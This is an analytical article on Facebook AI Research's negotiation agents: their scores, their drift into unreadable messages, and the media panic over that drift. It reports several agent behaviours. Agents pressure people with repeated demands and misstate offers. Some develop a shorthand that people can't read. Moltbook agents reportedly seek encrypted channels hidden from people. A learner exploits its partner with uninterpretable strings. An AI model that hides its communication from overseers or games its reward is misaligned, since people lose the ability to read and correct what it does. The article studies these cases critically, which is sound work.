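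Lewis showed such a misunderstanding in his talk. A person offered the agent a book and claimed the hats and balls. The agent replied, "OK, so you get the book and I get the rest", which reversed the offer. The person corrected it, but the agent asked for the hats and balls again. The person's next message began with "NO" repeated six times.

Weighting by the probability of the deal does not prevent this. A false restatement can be clear about who gets what, so the network may assign that deal a high probability even though the partner never agreed to it.

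### Gains against the imitation model

Planning still worked very well against the imitation model. The table shows all four systems in that test.

| System, against the imitation model | Own score | Opponent's score | Combined score in agreed deals | Agreement | Pareto optimal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imitation model | 5.4 | 5.5 | 12.4 | 87.9% | 49.6% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 7.1 | 4.2 | 12.6 | 89.9% | 58.6% |
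| ROLLOUTS | 7.3 | 5.1 | 13.4 | 92.9% | 63.7% |
| RL+ROLLOUTS | 8.3 | 4.2 | 13.3 | 94.4% | 74.8% |

Rollouts alone raised the agent's score about as much as reinforcement learning had, but lowered the opponent's score much less. ROLLOUTS scored 7.3 to its opponent's 5.1. Its score was 1.9 points higher than the imitation model's in the same position, while its opponent's was only 0.4 lower. The combined score in agreed deals rose by one point, so planning helped the two sides find better trades and also helped the agent win a larger share.

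With reinforcement learning added, the agent scored 8.3 and its opponent 4.2. This time the agent's extra point came almost entirely from its opponent, whose score fell by 0.9, and the combined score in agreed deals hardly changed.

However, the test was close to ideal for planning. ROLLOUTS simulated its partner with the imitation model, and its actual opponent was that same model. The planner therefore had an exact model of how its opponent turned a conversation into a reply, and lacked only the opponent's values. Facebook wrote that the model's predictions were accurate enough for rollouts to improve negotiation dramatically. These scores support that claim for an opponent built from the same network, but they don't measure how well the simulations predict a person.

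The agents' choices also moved further from what people would have said. Among the 2,083 human messages used for ranking, the one a person had sent came 844th on average with ROLLOUTS and 860th with RL+ROLLOUTS, compared with 522nd for the imitation model. Rollouts change which messages the agent chooses without retraining the network, so its underlying command of English stays the same.

### Comparison with AlphaGo

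FAIR built on methods from game-playing programs, especially AlphaGo, which beat the European Go champion Fan Hui five games to none. Like FAIR's agents, AlphaGo learned first from human examples and then by reinforcement learning, and it looked ahead before moving. But its search was much more elaborate, as Silver, Huang and colleagues explained in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (2016). Simple rollouts, which sample both players' moves to the end of the game, had produced superhuman play in backgammon and Scrabble but only weak amateur play in Go.

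AlphaGo therefore combined rollouts with a search tree, a record of the positions it had explored and how well each move had turned out. It directed later simulations towards moves that had done well, or that its network rated highly but it had rarely tried. It also used a second network to estimate who would win from a position, and averaged that estimate with the result of a rollout. FAIR's agent had neither a tree nor a network for evaluating positions. It ran five simulations for every candidate, even when the first few went badly.

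The tree also shifts AlphaGo's search toward the opponent's strongest replies as simulations accumulate, whereas the simulated partner in FAIR's method only gives typical replies. In Go, a program can look for the opponent's best move because both players see the whole board and one side's win is the other's loss. A negotiation agent would need to know its partner's values to find the partner's best reply, but those values are hidden from it.

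Lewis and colleagues proposed using tree search to choose the partner's simulated responses, but warned about the number of possible moves. A Go player has about 250 legal moves in a typical position, according to Silver and colleagues, and a negotiator can choose from far more messages in a single turn.

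## How the agents fared against people

Lewis and colleagues also tested all four systems against people. The agents no longer had a familiar opponent, and their results were much worse than against the imitation model.

### The test

FAIR recruited the human partners on Amazon Mechanical Turk, as it had for the training dialogues, and used scenarios held out from training. It told the workers that they were bargaining with another person, which had been true in the training dialogues, but the other player was now one of the agents.

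Few of the workers appeared to realise that they were negotiating with a machine, according to Lewis and colleagues, and Facebook repeated this in its announcement as a sign of the agents' fluent English. Neither source gives a count or mentions asking the workers afterwards, so the judgement may rest on how rarely anyone raised it in the chat. The workers also had little reason to be suspicious, since FAIR had told them their partner was human and the conversations were short and about three kinds of object. The agents' English was good enough not to reveal them in this game, but someone looking for a machine would have been harder to fool.

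The table shows the results. The scores for all dialogues count failed talks as zero.

| System, against people | Own score, all | Person's score, all | Own score, agreed | Person's score, agreed | Agreement | Pareto optimal deals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imitation model | 4.7 | 5.8 | 6.2 | 7.6 | 76.5% | 66.2% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 4.3 | 5.0 | 6.4 | 7.5 | 67.3% | 69.1% |
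| ROLLOUTS | 5.2 | 5.4 | 7.1 | 7.4 | 72.1% | 78.3% |
| RL+ROLLOUTS | 4.6 | 4.2 | 8.0 | 7.1 | 57.2% | 82.4% |

(One pair of figures in the last row doesn't quite fit. A person who scores 7.1 in 57.2% of dialogues and zero in the rest averages 4.1, not 4.2. The difference is too small to matter.)

### Better deals, but fewer of them

The three systems built to maximize their score all averaged more points per deal than the imitation model, but closed fewer deals. RL+ROLLOUTS had the highest average, at 8.0 points per deal, and the lowest deal rate, at 57.2% of its conversations. Across all its conversations, it averaged 4.6 points to its partners' 4.2, making it the only system to outscore the people it played.

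That lead came from its partners scoring lower. People scored 5.8 against the imitation model but 4.2 against RL+ROLLOUTS, whose own score of 4.6 was slightly below the imitation model's 4.7. At 8.0 points per deal, RL+ROLLOUTS would have needed to reach agreement in 65% of its conversations to match the 5.2 that ROLLOUTS scored.

The two sides' combined score shows how much value each pairing produced. The last row is for two people, and its two scores are based on the assumption that the 6.0 average in the human dialogues includes failed talks.

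| Pairing | Combined score, all dialogues | Combined score, agreed deals | Dialogues ending in a Pareto optimal deal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imitation model and person | 10.5 | 13.8 | 51% |
| Reinforcement learning only and person | 9.3 | 13.9 | 47% |
| ROLLOUTS and person | 10.6 | 14.5 | 56% |
| RL+ROLLOUTS and person | 8.8 | 15.1 | 47% |
| Two people | 12.0 | 15.0 | 62% |

RL+ROLLOUTS was the best of the four systems, and as good as a pair of people, when only completed deals were counted. It was the worst when all negotiations were counted, because the failed ones lost more value than its better deals added. Both systems trained by reinforcement learning produced less in total than the one that only imitated people.

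The averages for agreed deals probably also overstate how well the harder bargainers did. When the two players want different things, even a stubborn agent can get most of what it asks for and leave its partner content. When they want the same things, a stubborn agent is more likely to end up with no deal, which the average excludes. Part of RL+ROLLOUTS's 8.0 may therefore come from the easier scenarios in which people were still willing to agree. The partners' scores fit this explanation, since people who reached a deal with RL+ROLLOUTS still averaged 7.1 points.

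### How the published claims hold up

In their introduction, Lewis and colleagues claimed to show for the first time that end-to-end dialogue agents trained by reinforcement learning outperform supervised ones in negotiations with people. The scores over all dialogues don't support this. The imitation model scored 4.7, and the model trained by reinforcement learning scored 4.3. The planner scored 5.2 without reinforcement learning and 4.6 with it (RL+ROLLOUTS).

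The claim does hold on two other measures. Both systems trained by reinforcement learning scored more per agreed deal than the imitation model, and both did better relative to their partners. The imitation model finished 1.1 points behind the people it played, reinforcement learning alone finished 0.7 behind, and RL+ROLLOUTS finished 0.4 ahead. But the training rewarded only the agent's own points, with zero for a failed negotiation, and that score did not improve when the agents negotiated with people.

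The evidence for planning is stronger. ROLLOUTS scored half a point higher than the imitation model and came within 0.2 points of its human partners, while the combined score stayed about the same. The paper's broader claim that reasoning towards a goal also outperforms imitation with people is fair for this system.

Facebook wrote that the performance of its best agent, RL+ROLLOUTS, "matched that of human negotiators" and that it got better deals about as often as worse ones. The agent did match its human partners, scoring 4.6 points to their 4.2, but people negotiating with each other did better, scoring 6.0 points each and reaching agreement 80.1% of the time. In the paper's comparison with human pairs, the best models had a higher agreement rate and better scores, but the models' results came from negotiations with the imitation model.

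The announcement also said that people sometimes walk away, whereas the model "negotiates until it achieves a successful outcome". However, more than two in five of RL+ROLLOUTS's conversations with people ended without agreement, and neither side scored any points. Facebook may have meant only that the agent itself never gave up, but readers would be unlikely to guess the agreement rate from that sentence.

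Lewis and colleagues described some of these differences as significant, but they reported neither a test of statistical significance nor the number of conversations each system had with people. If each system had 250 conversations, roughly one per held-out scenario, the gap between two agreement rates would have a standard error (the typical size of a chance fluctuation) of about 4 percentage points. The 19-point gap between the imitation model and RL+ROLLOUTS would then be far too large to attribute to chance.

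The gap of 0.4 points between the imitation model and reinforcement learning alone would be much less certain. Failed talks by themselves would give it a standard error of about 0.25, and differences among the deals would add to that. So the table is weak evidence that reinforcement learning made the agent score worse with people, but better evidence that the large gain against the imitation model, from 5.4 to 7.1, did not carry over to talks with people.

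### Why people walked away

Lewis and colleagues attributed the failed talks largely to aggressive tactics, such as repeating the same demand. Repetition worked on the frozen partner because each repeat was another chance for it to accept at random. If it accepted 40% of the time regardless of the offer, a demand made four times would have an 87% chance (1 − 0.6⁴) of being accepted at least once.

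RL+ROLLOUTS reached agreement with the imitation model in 94.4% of their games, 37 percentage points more often than with people. The imitation model agreed with people only 11 points less often than with a copy of itself. Someone who has refused a demand twice has reasons for refusing, and hearing it a third time mostly shows them that the other side will not move. RL+ROLLOUTS had practised against the more accommodating imitation model, so it had little opportunity to learn when to stop pushing.

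The people who walked away gave up points but may not have lost any money. If FAIR kept the payment terms from its data collection, someone whose stubborn partner would agree only to a deal worth 3 points to them would have earned the same by quitting.

Experiments with real stakes show that people weigh fairness as well as money. *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026) describes one such experiment, run in a laboratory in Osaka. Participants divided 100 points with another participant or with a GPT-based agent, taking turns to make up to three offers. Each delay reduced the value of a deal, and both sides got nothing if the responder refused the last offer. The experimenters paid each participant for one of ten rounds, at 40 yen a point.

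Participants were not significantly more or less willing to accept an unfair offer from the AI than from a person. They became significantly more willing to accept one from the AI when its earnings might go to another participant. They offered less to the AI than to human opponents. If the same pattern held in FAIR's game, telling the workers they were facing an AI would not have turned the failed talks into deals, and the agents might have received worse offers. This is a guess, because the two games are quite different, and Vaccaro and Curhan (2026) wrote in *Personality Engineering with AI Agents* that the evidence is mixed on whether people treat AI negotiators like human ones.

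Conversations with RL+ROLLOUTS lasted 7.2 turns on average, against 5.3 with the imitation model. Lewis and colleagues took this as a sign that the agent accepted deals less quickly. Part of the difference may come from failed conversations, because players could quit only after ten turns, so each walkout raised the average. If all the failed conversations lasted exactly ten turns, the successful ones averaged about 5.1 turns for RL+ROLLOUTS and 3.9 for the imitation model, a gap of 1.2 turns instead of 1.9.

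### A case where holding out worked

Lewis and colleagues printed one dialogue as an example of a model stubbornly holding out for the maximum score. The items to divide were one book, one hat and three balls. The book was worth 6 points to RL+ROLLOUTS, the hat 4 and the balls nothing. For the person, the book was worth 3 points, the hat 1 and each ball 2.

The agent opened by offering the balls in exchange for the hat and the book. The person refused, asked for the book and offered everything else. The agent replied "Ok" and then claimed the book and the hat again. The person checked that they would get all the balls, the agent confirmed it, and the two agreed to the deal. The agent scored 10 and the person 6.

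The agent's stubbornness also helped the person. The person's own proposal would have given them only the book, worth 3 points, and left the agent with 4. The agent's demand doubled the person's score to 6 and raised the combined total from 7 to 16, the highest this pool allows. Their priorities were compatible enough that the agent could insist on everything it valued and still leave the person with most of what they wanted.

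| Split | Agent | Person | Combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person's proposal: book to the person, the rest to the agent | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| The deal: book and hat to the agent, balls to the person | 10 | 6 | 16 |
| Alternative: hat to the agent, the rest to the person | 4 | 9 | 13 |

The same insistence would work badly if the person also valued only the book and the hat. The agent's demand would leave the person with three worthless balls, so the person would lose nothing by quitting. The agent cannot see which situation it is in, so it has to learn from the person's refusals, and repeating the demand makes poor use of them.

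(In this dialogue the agent offered its worthless items openly from the start. In others it asked for them first, which is the feigned interest that a later section examines.)

### Copied sentences and new ones

When two imitation models talked to each other, they copied 76% of their messages from the training data. Lewis and colleagues read the rest and judged the vast majority to be fluent English sentences when each was read on its own. They concluded that neural models tend to repeat what they have seen, because it is safer, but can generalise when necessary.

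Lewis and colleagues gave no such figure for the other systems or for conversations with people, so we can't infer from the 76% how often RL+ROLLOUTS wrote something new for a human partner. The task also partly explains the high rate of copying. With three kinds of item and about eight words a turn, there are few natural ways to ask for two hats, and people repeat one another too.

Still, the copying helps explain why few workers noticed anything odd, since most of what the imitation model wrote was text that a person had typed in the same game. The qualification "in isolation" matters for the rest, because a sentence can be good English and make no sense as a reply. RL+ROLLOUTS made this kind of error when it agreed and then made a new demand, as it tended to do.

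### Language models at the bargaining table

Large language models now produce fluent replies easily, but negotiation agents still face a trade-off between getting good terms and closing a deal. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) ran a competition in which people wrote instructions for agents built on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. The agents negotiated with one another about 120,000 times. Agents with warmer instructions reached deals more often but claimed less value in them, while dominant agents claimed more. When there were several issues to trade, warm agents earned more points overall because their extra deals more than made up for the worse terms.

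Negotiating agents now rarely fail to agree with each other. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) recorded agreement in 98.9% of 9,840 negotiations between language models playing a buyer and a seller in a supply chain. FAIR's results are a reason for caution about such figures, because RL+ROLLOUTS also reached agreement nearly every time with other agents but less often with people.

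*Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (Liao, Tomlin and Klein, 2024) found that language models trained by self-play on FAIR's game scored 2.5 to 6 times as much with people as they had before that training. In a harder test, *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5 bargain with students who were finishing a negotiation course at an elite American business school.

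In one exercise, the student was selling a property to GPT-5, and they negotiated only the price. In the other, a recruiter and a candidate negotiated several terms of a job offer, and GPT-5 could play either role. Each side had a private fallback, the payoff it would get without a deal. Zhu and colleagues measured how the two sides divided the "pie", meaning the value a deal created beyond both fallbacks.

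| GPT-5 against business students | Property price | Job offer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completed sessions | 89 | 55 |
| Sessions ending in a deal | 92.1% | 92.7% |
| Sessions in the main analysis | 68 | 40 |
| GPT-5's average share of the pie | 60.3% | 46.2% |
| Students' average share of the pie | 39.7% | 53.8% |

GPT-5 took significantly more than the students in the price negotiation, both on its own and with added software that tracked the state of the talks and planned its strategy. In the job negotiation, where it always had that software, the students' small lead was not statistically significant, even though they had just been coached in this kind of bargaining.

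GPT-5's deal rate was above 92%, compared with 57.2% for RL+ROLLOUTS, and it also won a larger share of the pie when only price was at stake. Not all of the improvement is due to the model. The students closed a deal by accepting written terms, so the two sides could not record different splits by mistake. They also had course credit and a cash lottery as incentives, and Zhu and colleagues counted only completed sessions. Business school students are probably tougher opponents than crowd workers earning 15 cents, but they may also be more patient.

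In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents bargained for people instead of against them. Anthropic recruited 69 of its employees, gave each a $100 budget and had its Claude model interview them about what they wanted to buy and sell. Claude agents then traded on their behalf in a company chat channel for a week, without checking back before agreeing to a deal. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees exchanged the actual goods.

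Anthropic also ran three parallel versions of the market that did not lead to real exchanges. In two of the four versions, each employee had an even chance of being represented by Claude Opus 4.5 or by Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Employees with Opus completed about two more deals each than those with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The median price in the market was $12.

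Some employees had asked their agents to bargain hard. These instructions had no statistically significant effect on whether items sold, or on prices once Anthropic accounted for those sellers' higher asking prices. In the competition, the tone of the instructions did matter. The setting may explain the difference, since Anthropic noted that it had not made the market especially competitive, and the participants were volunteers trading with colleagues.

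The employees did not notice when they had the weaker negotiator. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated deals by Opus agents at 4.05 and those by Haiku agents at 4.06. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku had got them. Unlike FAIR's workers, who could see their partner's demands and refuse them, these employees saw the deals only after their agents had agreed to them.

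## How the agents drifted away from English

FAIR kept one agent frozen during reinforcement learning because updating both had "led to divergence from human language". Lewis and colleagues reported this in a single sentence, without an example, and their perplexity figures cover only the agents they kept. Facebook made a stronger claim in its announcement, writing that the agents "developed their own language for negotiating". Messages can move away from English by becoming incoherent as well as by turning into a code.

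The best-known evidence is a transcript that does not appear in the paper. Adrienne LaFrance of The Atlantic had noticed what she called "a buried line" about the agents' conversations, and Poetry Foundation's *Machines Develop Non-Human Language* (2017) picked this up on 16 June. Facebook then gave The Atlantic a sample conversation, which LaFrance published on 20 June in an article that also ran as Nextgov's *What an AI's Non-Human Language Actually Looks Like*. The conversation has twelve lines, six each from agents named Bob and Alice. One of Bob's lines reads "you i everything else", followed by a row of full stops. One of Alice's begins "balls have zero to me to me to me" and goes on like that until it breaks off.

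### How the drift came about

That summer, Lewis told Snopes, a fact-checking site, that in some early experiments the researchers had rewarded the agents only for achieving their goal. After thousands of conversations with each other, the agents were using words in ways that people wouldn't. Dhruv Batra, a co-author of the paper, gave the same explanation in Mark Wilson's *AI Is Inventing Languages Humans Can’t Understand* (2017), an article for Fast Company's design site: "There was no reward to sticking to English language."

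The training equations show why that matters. For a conversation $\tau$ between agents A and B, the log probability is a sum of two parts, one for each speaker's words:

$$\log P(\tau) = \sum_{t \in A} \log p_{\theta_A}(x_t \mid x_{<t}, g_A) + \sum_{t \in B} \log p_{\theta_B}(x_t \mid x_{<t}, g_B)$$

With a frozen partner, training changes agent A's messages but not agent B's reactions to them. When both agents learn, A's score adjusts the messages and B's score adjusts the reactions, so both change together. The scores depend only on the final deals, so without the supervised updates on human dialogues, nothing in the training objective measures whether a message resembles what a person would write.

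An invented example shows how the wording could then move, one small step at a time:

1. Alice's network draws its words at random and produces a slightly odd message, such as "i i want the hats".
2. Bob's network is still close to English. It reacts as it would to the normal sentence, and the two reach a good deal.
3. The update makes all of Alice's words more likely, including the extra "i". If the deal was also good for Bob, it makes Bob's reaction to that wording more likely too.
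4. When the odd wording comes up again, Bob's network responds to it more reliably, so it earns points more often and gets further reinforcement.
5. Once the odd wording has become normal, the next oddity starts from there.

With a frozen partner, the third step changes only Alice. Suppose a clear English request earns Alice 8 points, and an odd one earns 8 if Bob reacts as intended but zero if the two end up recording different deals. If Bob reacts as intended a quarter of the time, the odd request earns 2 points on average. If Bob is frozen, that average stays at 2, and training will teach Alice to avoid the odd request. If Bob is also learning, he may come to react as intended every time, and then the two requests earn the same.

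At that point English no longer earns a higher score than other wordings that work, so the agents' choice among them is left to chance. Most ways of stringing together "i", "to" and "me" are not English, so random changes in wording will probably lead the agents away from it. English may also stop working as well as it did. The same parameters are used to read and write messages, and as training changes those parameters, nothing checks whether the network would still interpret a plain request for two hats correctly.

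This can happen even if the agents don't cooperate fully. Both get nothing if they record different splits, so each gains when the other understands which split it is proposing.

It's less clear how much each of FAIR's two safeguards, the frozen partner and the human text, helped stop the drift. Lewis and colleagues blamed updating both agents, while Lewis later stressed that the early experiments didn't reward good English. Those experiments may have lacked both safeguards, and FAIR published no comparison that adds them back one at a time. Readable English didn't guarantee good bargaining either. A spokesperson told LaFrance that after other adjustments to the model, the agents' conversations stayed interpretable but their strategies were bad.

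### What the transcript contains

The table shows word counts for each of the six exchanges. Bob speaks first in each, and all but one of Bob's lines contain "everything else".

| Exchange | Bob's first word | Bob's "i"s in total | Bob's longest run of "i" | What Alice's balls "have" | Alice's "to me"s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | i | 3 | 2 | zero | 8 |
| 2 | you | 1 | 1 | a ball | 7 |
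| 3 | i | 5 | 3 | a ball | 7 |
| 4 | i | 1 | 1 | zero | 8 |
| 5 | you | 5 | 5 | 0 | 8 |
| 6 | you | 3 | 3 | zero | 8 |

Alice's lines come in two versions, apart from one "0" in place of "zero". Lines with "zero" always have eight "to me"s and a stray "to", and lines with "a ball" always have seven "to me"s. The first four words determine the rest of the line, so the repetitions add no information.

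Bob's lines vary more. The longest run of "i" in a line ranges from one to five words, and the lines start with either "i" or "you". The number of full stops hardly changes. There are 14 after each "everything else" and 19 in the fourth exchange, where Bob's only word is "i".

There is one sign that Bob's network was reacting to Alice's. Bob's next line opens with "you" after all three of the lines he answers in which Alice's balls have "zero" or "0", and with "i" after both lines in which they have "a ball". Three "you"s and two "i"s in random order would match Alice's lines this well one time in ten. This is weak evidence, especially since the pattern was found by searching the transcript for patterns.

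Alice's replies to Bob show no similar pattern. Bob's longest run of "i" is one in two exchanges and three in two others. In each pair, Alice answers once with "zero" and once with "a ball". Her replies might still depend on Bob's messages, because her network could also have been reacting to something earlier in the conversation.

The conversation runs to twelve turns without an agreement, nearly twice the average for humans playing the game. LaFrance remarked that Alice did not seem to be budging from the original position.

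### The case for a working shorthand

Lewis told Snopes that the agents "in some sense" had a simple language that they could use with each other but that people found hard to understand. He had worked on the experiments, so his view counts for more than an outsider's guess based on twelve lines of transcript. The spokesperson also told LaFrance that, in Facebook's data, conversations like the one in the transcript sometimes still ended in successful negotiations, which supports Lewis's view.

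Batra told Wilson that in such a shorthand, saying "the" five times might mean that the speaker wanted five copies of an item. He compared this to the shorthands that human communities create.

Batra was explaining the general idea, and the word "the" does not occur in the transcript. Later writers applied his example to the actual messages. IFLScience reported a suggestion that the number of repeated words might stand for the number of items, but added that this could be wrong because nobody could translate the messages. Kahn (2026) presented the suggestion as a translation in the Fortune article *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic*, explaining that an agent would write "i i can i i i everything else" to mean that it would take three items and leave the rest.

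That translation counts the three "i"s after "can" and ignores the two before it. Bob's runs of one to five are plausible numbers of items, but so is almost any small number when the pool has five to seven items. Alice's lines fit the idea worse, because if each "to me" stood for an item, four of the six lines would claim eight items, more than any pool in the published game contained.

Several accounts also called the code efficient. Ryan Lowe, a doctoral student and OpenAI intern, told The Register (*Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?*) that agents in such settings often find it more efficient to "speak in Morse code". This may be true of other experiments, but Alice's lines average about 19 words, compared with 7.6 for a human turn in the same game. FAIR's score did not penalize length, so training did not directly encourage shorter messages.

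The successful negotiations are the best evidence that the words carried meaning, but they don't prove it. Both agents could see the pool and had trained together, so they could have learned a fixed rule, such as giving the hats to Alice and everything else to Bob, and often recorded matching deals regardless of what they wrote.

### The case for a network stuck in a loop

Mark Liberman, a linguist at the University of Pennsylvania, called the transcript strikingly similar to what Google Translate produced when people gave it nonsense. His Language Log post, *balls have zero to me to me to me to me to*, was published on the same day as LaFrance's article.

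He had collected examples two months earlier in Language Log's *What a tangled web they weave*. When he typed a pair of Japanese characters over and over, the system returned English that grew longer and stranger. One result began "There are no items on to" and continued with a long row of "To"s. Other results repeated whole phrases.

Google's system at the time was also a recurrent network, though far larger than FAIR's and with a different kind of gated unit. Liberman explained in Language Log's *Electric sheep* that recurrence can turn meaningless input into elaborate output that still resembles the training data. He thought this was most likely with input very unlike what the network had trained on.

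Two drifting agents would give each other that kind of input. Bob's network had learned from human dialogues, which are unlikely to contain eight "to me"s in a row, and Alice's network had to process long rows of full stops. Each strange message would have made it harder for the other network to produce a normal reply.

A loop can also keep itself going within a single message. After "to me to me", the network's state may be almost the same as after the first "to me", so it is likely to produce "to" again. FAIR's temperature setting would have strengthened this effect if the early experiments used it. Suppose that after "me" the network gives "to" a probability of 80% and the end of the turn 20%. At that setting, the probability of another "to" rises to 94%, and the probability of eight repeats in a row rises from 17% to 62%.

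Reinforcement learning could have made the loops worse. Because every word in a successful conversation gets some credit, a message with eight "to me"s reinforces the same step eight times. Nothing in the score would have taught the agent to stop, either. Four of Alice's lines break off after exactly 20 words, in the middle of a "to me", which looks more like a cut-off than an ending. (A simple limit of 20 doesn't fit all the lines, though, because two of Bob's reach 22 if each full stop counts as a word.)

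The agents' repetitions could have had a function even though they resembled output from Google Translate. Bob and Alice had trained together on the results of their conversations, whereas Google's system had not learned its output by being rewarded for it.

Both explanations can be true of the same line. A message might carry information in its opening words and then run into a meaningless loop, which would fit Alice's messages well. "Zero" or "a ball" could have made a difference to Bob's network even if the repeated "to me" did not. It is doubtful that "balls have zero to me" is the remains of an English sentence saying that the balls are worth nothing to Alice. She switches between it and "balls have a ball to me", which has no such obvious reading, while the values presumably stay the same.

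### What would settle the question

The transcript omits the pool of items, the two agents' value functions and the final deal. With the value functions, a reader could check whether Bob's runs of "i" corresponded to items that were valuable to Bob. One conversation would still be weak evidence, because Facebook did not say how it chose this example or how often the agents wrote this way.

Success rates and scores for many such conversations would be more useful. Each player's values add up to 10, and they are randomly generated in the same way for both players. Any fixed rule for dividing the pool would therefore earn the two sides a combined average of 10 points, because moving an item from one side to the other doesn't change the expected total. A combined score well above 10, with failed talks counted as zero, would suggest that the agents were communicating information about their values.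 Detecting this would take many conversations, since even two imitation models bargaining in ordinary English averaged only 10.9 on the same measure.

The most direct test would be to change a message, such as by replacing Alice's "zero" with "a ball" or cutting the eight "to me"s to three, and let the conversation continue with the same pool and values. The altered words mattered if the recorded deals changed in a consistent way, and were padding if the deals stayed the same. This test requires the trained networks as well as the transcript, and neither FAIR nor Facebook reported doing it.

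Without such a test, the description "simple language" is based on the researchers' impression and a spokesperson's remark. Some words in these conversations probably affected the other agent, since training gave both agents an incentive to react to each other. There is almost no evidence that the number of repetitions encoded a number of items. Liberman also thought there was too little information to tell whether the agents had anything like a new human language, though he said it probably wasn't one.

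### What gives an invented code structure

In other experiments, agents did invent codes that worked, and Batra co-wrote a paper on one of these experiments in the same month. *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (Kottur, Moura and colleagues, 2017) describes the training of two agents that began without any English and had to give meaning to the initially meaningless symbols they exchanged.

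The agents played a guessing game about objects that differed in colour, shape and line style. Each attribute had four values, which made 64 objects. One agent, the answerer, saw an object. The other, the questioner, had to find out two of its attributes, such as colour and shape, but only the questioner knew which two. Each agent sent one symbol in each of two rounds, and then the questioner guessed. Both agents received a reward of 1 for a fully correct guess and −10 for anything else. As in FAIR's study, the researchers trained the agents with REINFORCE. They held back a fifth of the objects to see whether the agents' code would work for combinations they had never discussed.

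| Symbols available to questioner and answerer | Answerer remembers earlier rounds | Correct on training objects | Correct on new objects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 64 and 64 | Yes | 100% | 25.6% |
| 3 and 12 | Yes | 100% | 38.5% |
| 3 and 4 | No | 100% | 74.4% |

When each agent had 64 symbols to choose from, the answerer mostly ignored the questions and used its two symbols as a code name for the whole object. This worked perfectly for the objects in training, but the agents had no agreed names for new ones.

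Kottur and colleagues then gave the questioner three symbols, enough for one per attribute, and the answerer twelve, enough for one per value. They expected the agents to assign the symbols this way, but the agents did not. The questioner indicated both attributes with its first symbol, and the answerer used the two symbols it sent together to identify one of the 16 possible answers, with the second having no meaning without the first.

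The last version cut the answerer's vocabulary to four symbols and erased its memory after each round. The answerer could no longer tell the first round from the second, so a symbol had to mean the same thing in both. The questioner used one symbol to ask about shape, another for colour and a third for style. The answerer's "1" always meant blue in reply to a question about colour. The agents could combine these symbols to describe objects they had never seen.

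The test on new objects was probably small. The percentages match 20, 30 and 58 correct answers out of 78, the number of cases that 13 held-out objects and six ordered pairs of attributes would give. If so, the first improvement was ten cases, while the second is large enough to take seriously. Kottur and colleagues changed the vocabulary and the memory together in the last step, so the result doesn't show how much each mattered.

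In all three versions, the agents learned a code that worked for every object in training. A code can therefore be effective even if people can't read it, so the apparent nonsense in Bob and Alice's messages doesn't rule out a working code. But the agents in those experiments gave individual symbols stable meanings only when the researchers left them few alternatives. FAIR's agents had a vocabulary of ordinary words, far larger than they needed for three kinds of item, and a network that carried information from one turn to the next. If they did develop a code, they had no particular reason to give each word a fixed meaning, so translating it word by word is probably the wrong way to read it.

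The comparison has limits because FAIR's agents started from English and partly competed with each other. They could have kept some English structure for a while, as the phrase "everything else" suggests, whereas the agents in the guessing game had none to start with.

### The story that Facebook shut the agents down

In late July 2017, news outlets began to report, falsely, that Facebook had shut down its agents because they had invented a language. Lewis told Snopes that there was no panic and that the project was still going. The researchers wanted agents that could talk to people, so they changed the training and stopped the experiments in which the wording drifted. Batra called the coverage "clickbaity and irresponsible" and wrote on his Facebook page that changing an experiment's parameters is not the same as "shutting down AI", according to Business Standard's *Media coverage of Facebook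 AI malfunction irresponsible* (2017). The reports also got the timing wrong, since Lewis and colleagues had already described the frozen partner in June, some six weeks before the headlines appeared.

BOOM, an Indian fact-checking site, traced how the story grew. In an article of 14 July, Wilson asked whether people should let AI agents develop their own languages, and correctly reported that Facebook had decided to require English. Elon Musk warned American governors about the dangers of AI the next day, and later that month he and Mark Zuckerberg argued about it in public. Between 30 July and 1 August, several outlets combined Wilson's transcript excerpt with a supposed emergency shutdown. One widely used agency report even placed the incident a few days after Musk and Zuckerberg's argument.

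Wilson's article did contain other mistakes. It quoted Bob as writing "I can can I I everything else", with a second "can" that is not in the transcript LaFrance published. It also described the two competing agents as a "generative adversarial network", a different method in which one model produces samples, such as images, and a second is trained to tell them from real ones, while the first is trained to produce samples that the second classifies as real. Bob and Alice were both negotiators, and FAIR had no model checking whether a message looked real. Such a model, trained on human dialogues, would have penalised lines like Alice's and pushed the agents back towards English.

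The Register rejected the shutdown story but wrote that the researchers had found and fixed a "software bug", which is also misleading. As Lewis and Batra described it, the training raised the score, as the researchers had set it up to do. The researchers changed the training objective and the partner.

Batra returned to the episode in February 2026, when Moltbook, a discussion site on which only AI agents could post, drew similar headlines. Some of the agents appeared to be asking for encrypted channels where people could not read their messages. Batra told Kahn he felt he was watching the "same movie play out over and over again". He said people wanted to find intention and agency in things with "perfectly reasonable mechanistic explanations". He also suspected that the agents had learned from press coverage of his own experiment.

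Kahn pointed out that the two cases have different causes. Bob and Alice drifted because reinforcement learning kept changing both networks while they talked, whereas the agents on Moltbook ran on language models that were no longer learning from their conversations. A request for a secret channel was more likely an imitation of science fiction, or of people on sites such as Reddit asking to continue in private, and some posts may have been written on users' instructions. Kahn thought private codes would be more realistic if developers built agents that kept learning by reinforcement while working together.

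## How later agents for the same game were kept in English

FAIR's two safeguards kept its trained agent readable but did not remove the cause of the drift, because the same parameters still controlled both strategy and wording. The supervised updates that moved the wording back towards English also made the agent bargain more like the imitation model, which readily accepted offers.

Freezing the partner doesn't rule out gibberish either. Yarats and Lewis reported that a learner can earn a high reward by finding uninterpretable strings of words that did not appear in its partner's training. The partner's network still responds to these strings, and some of its responses will favour the learner.

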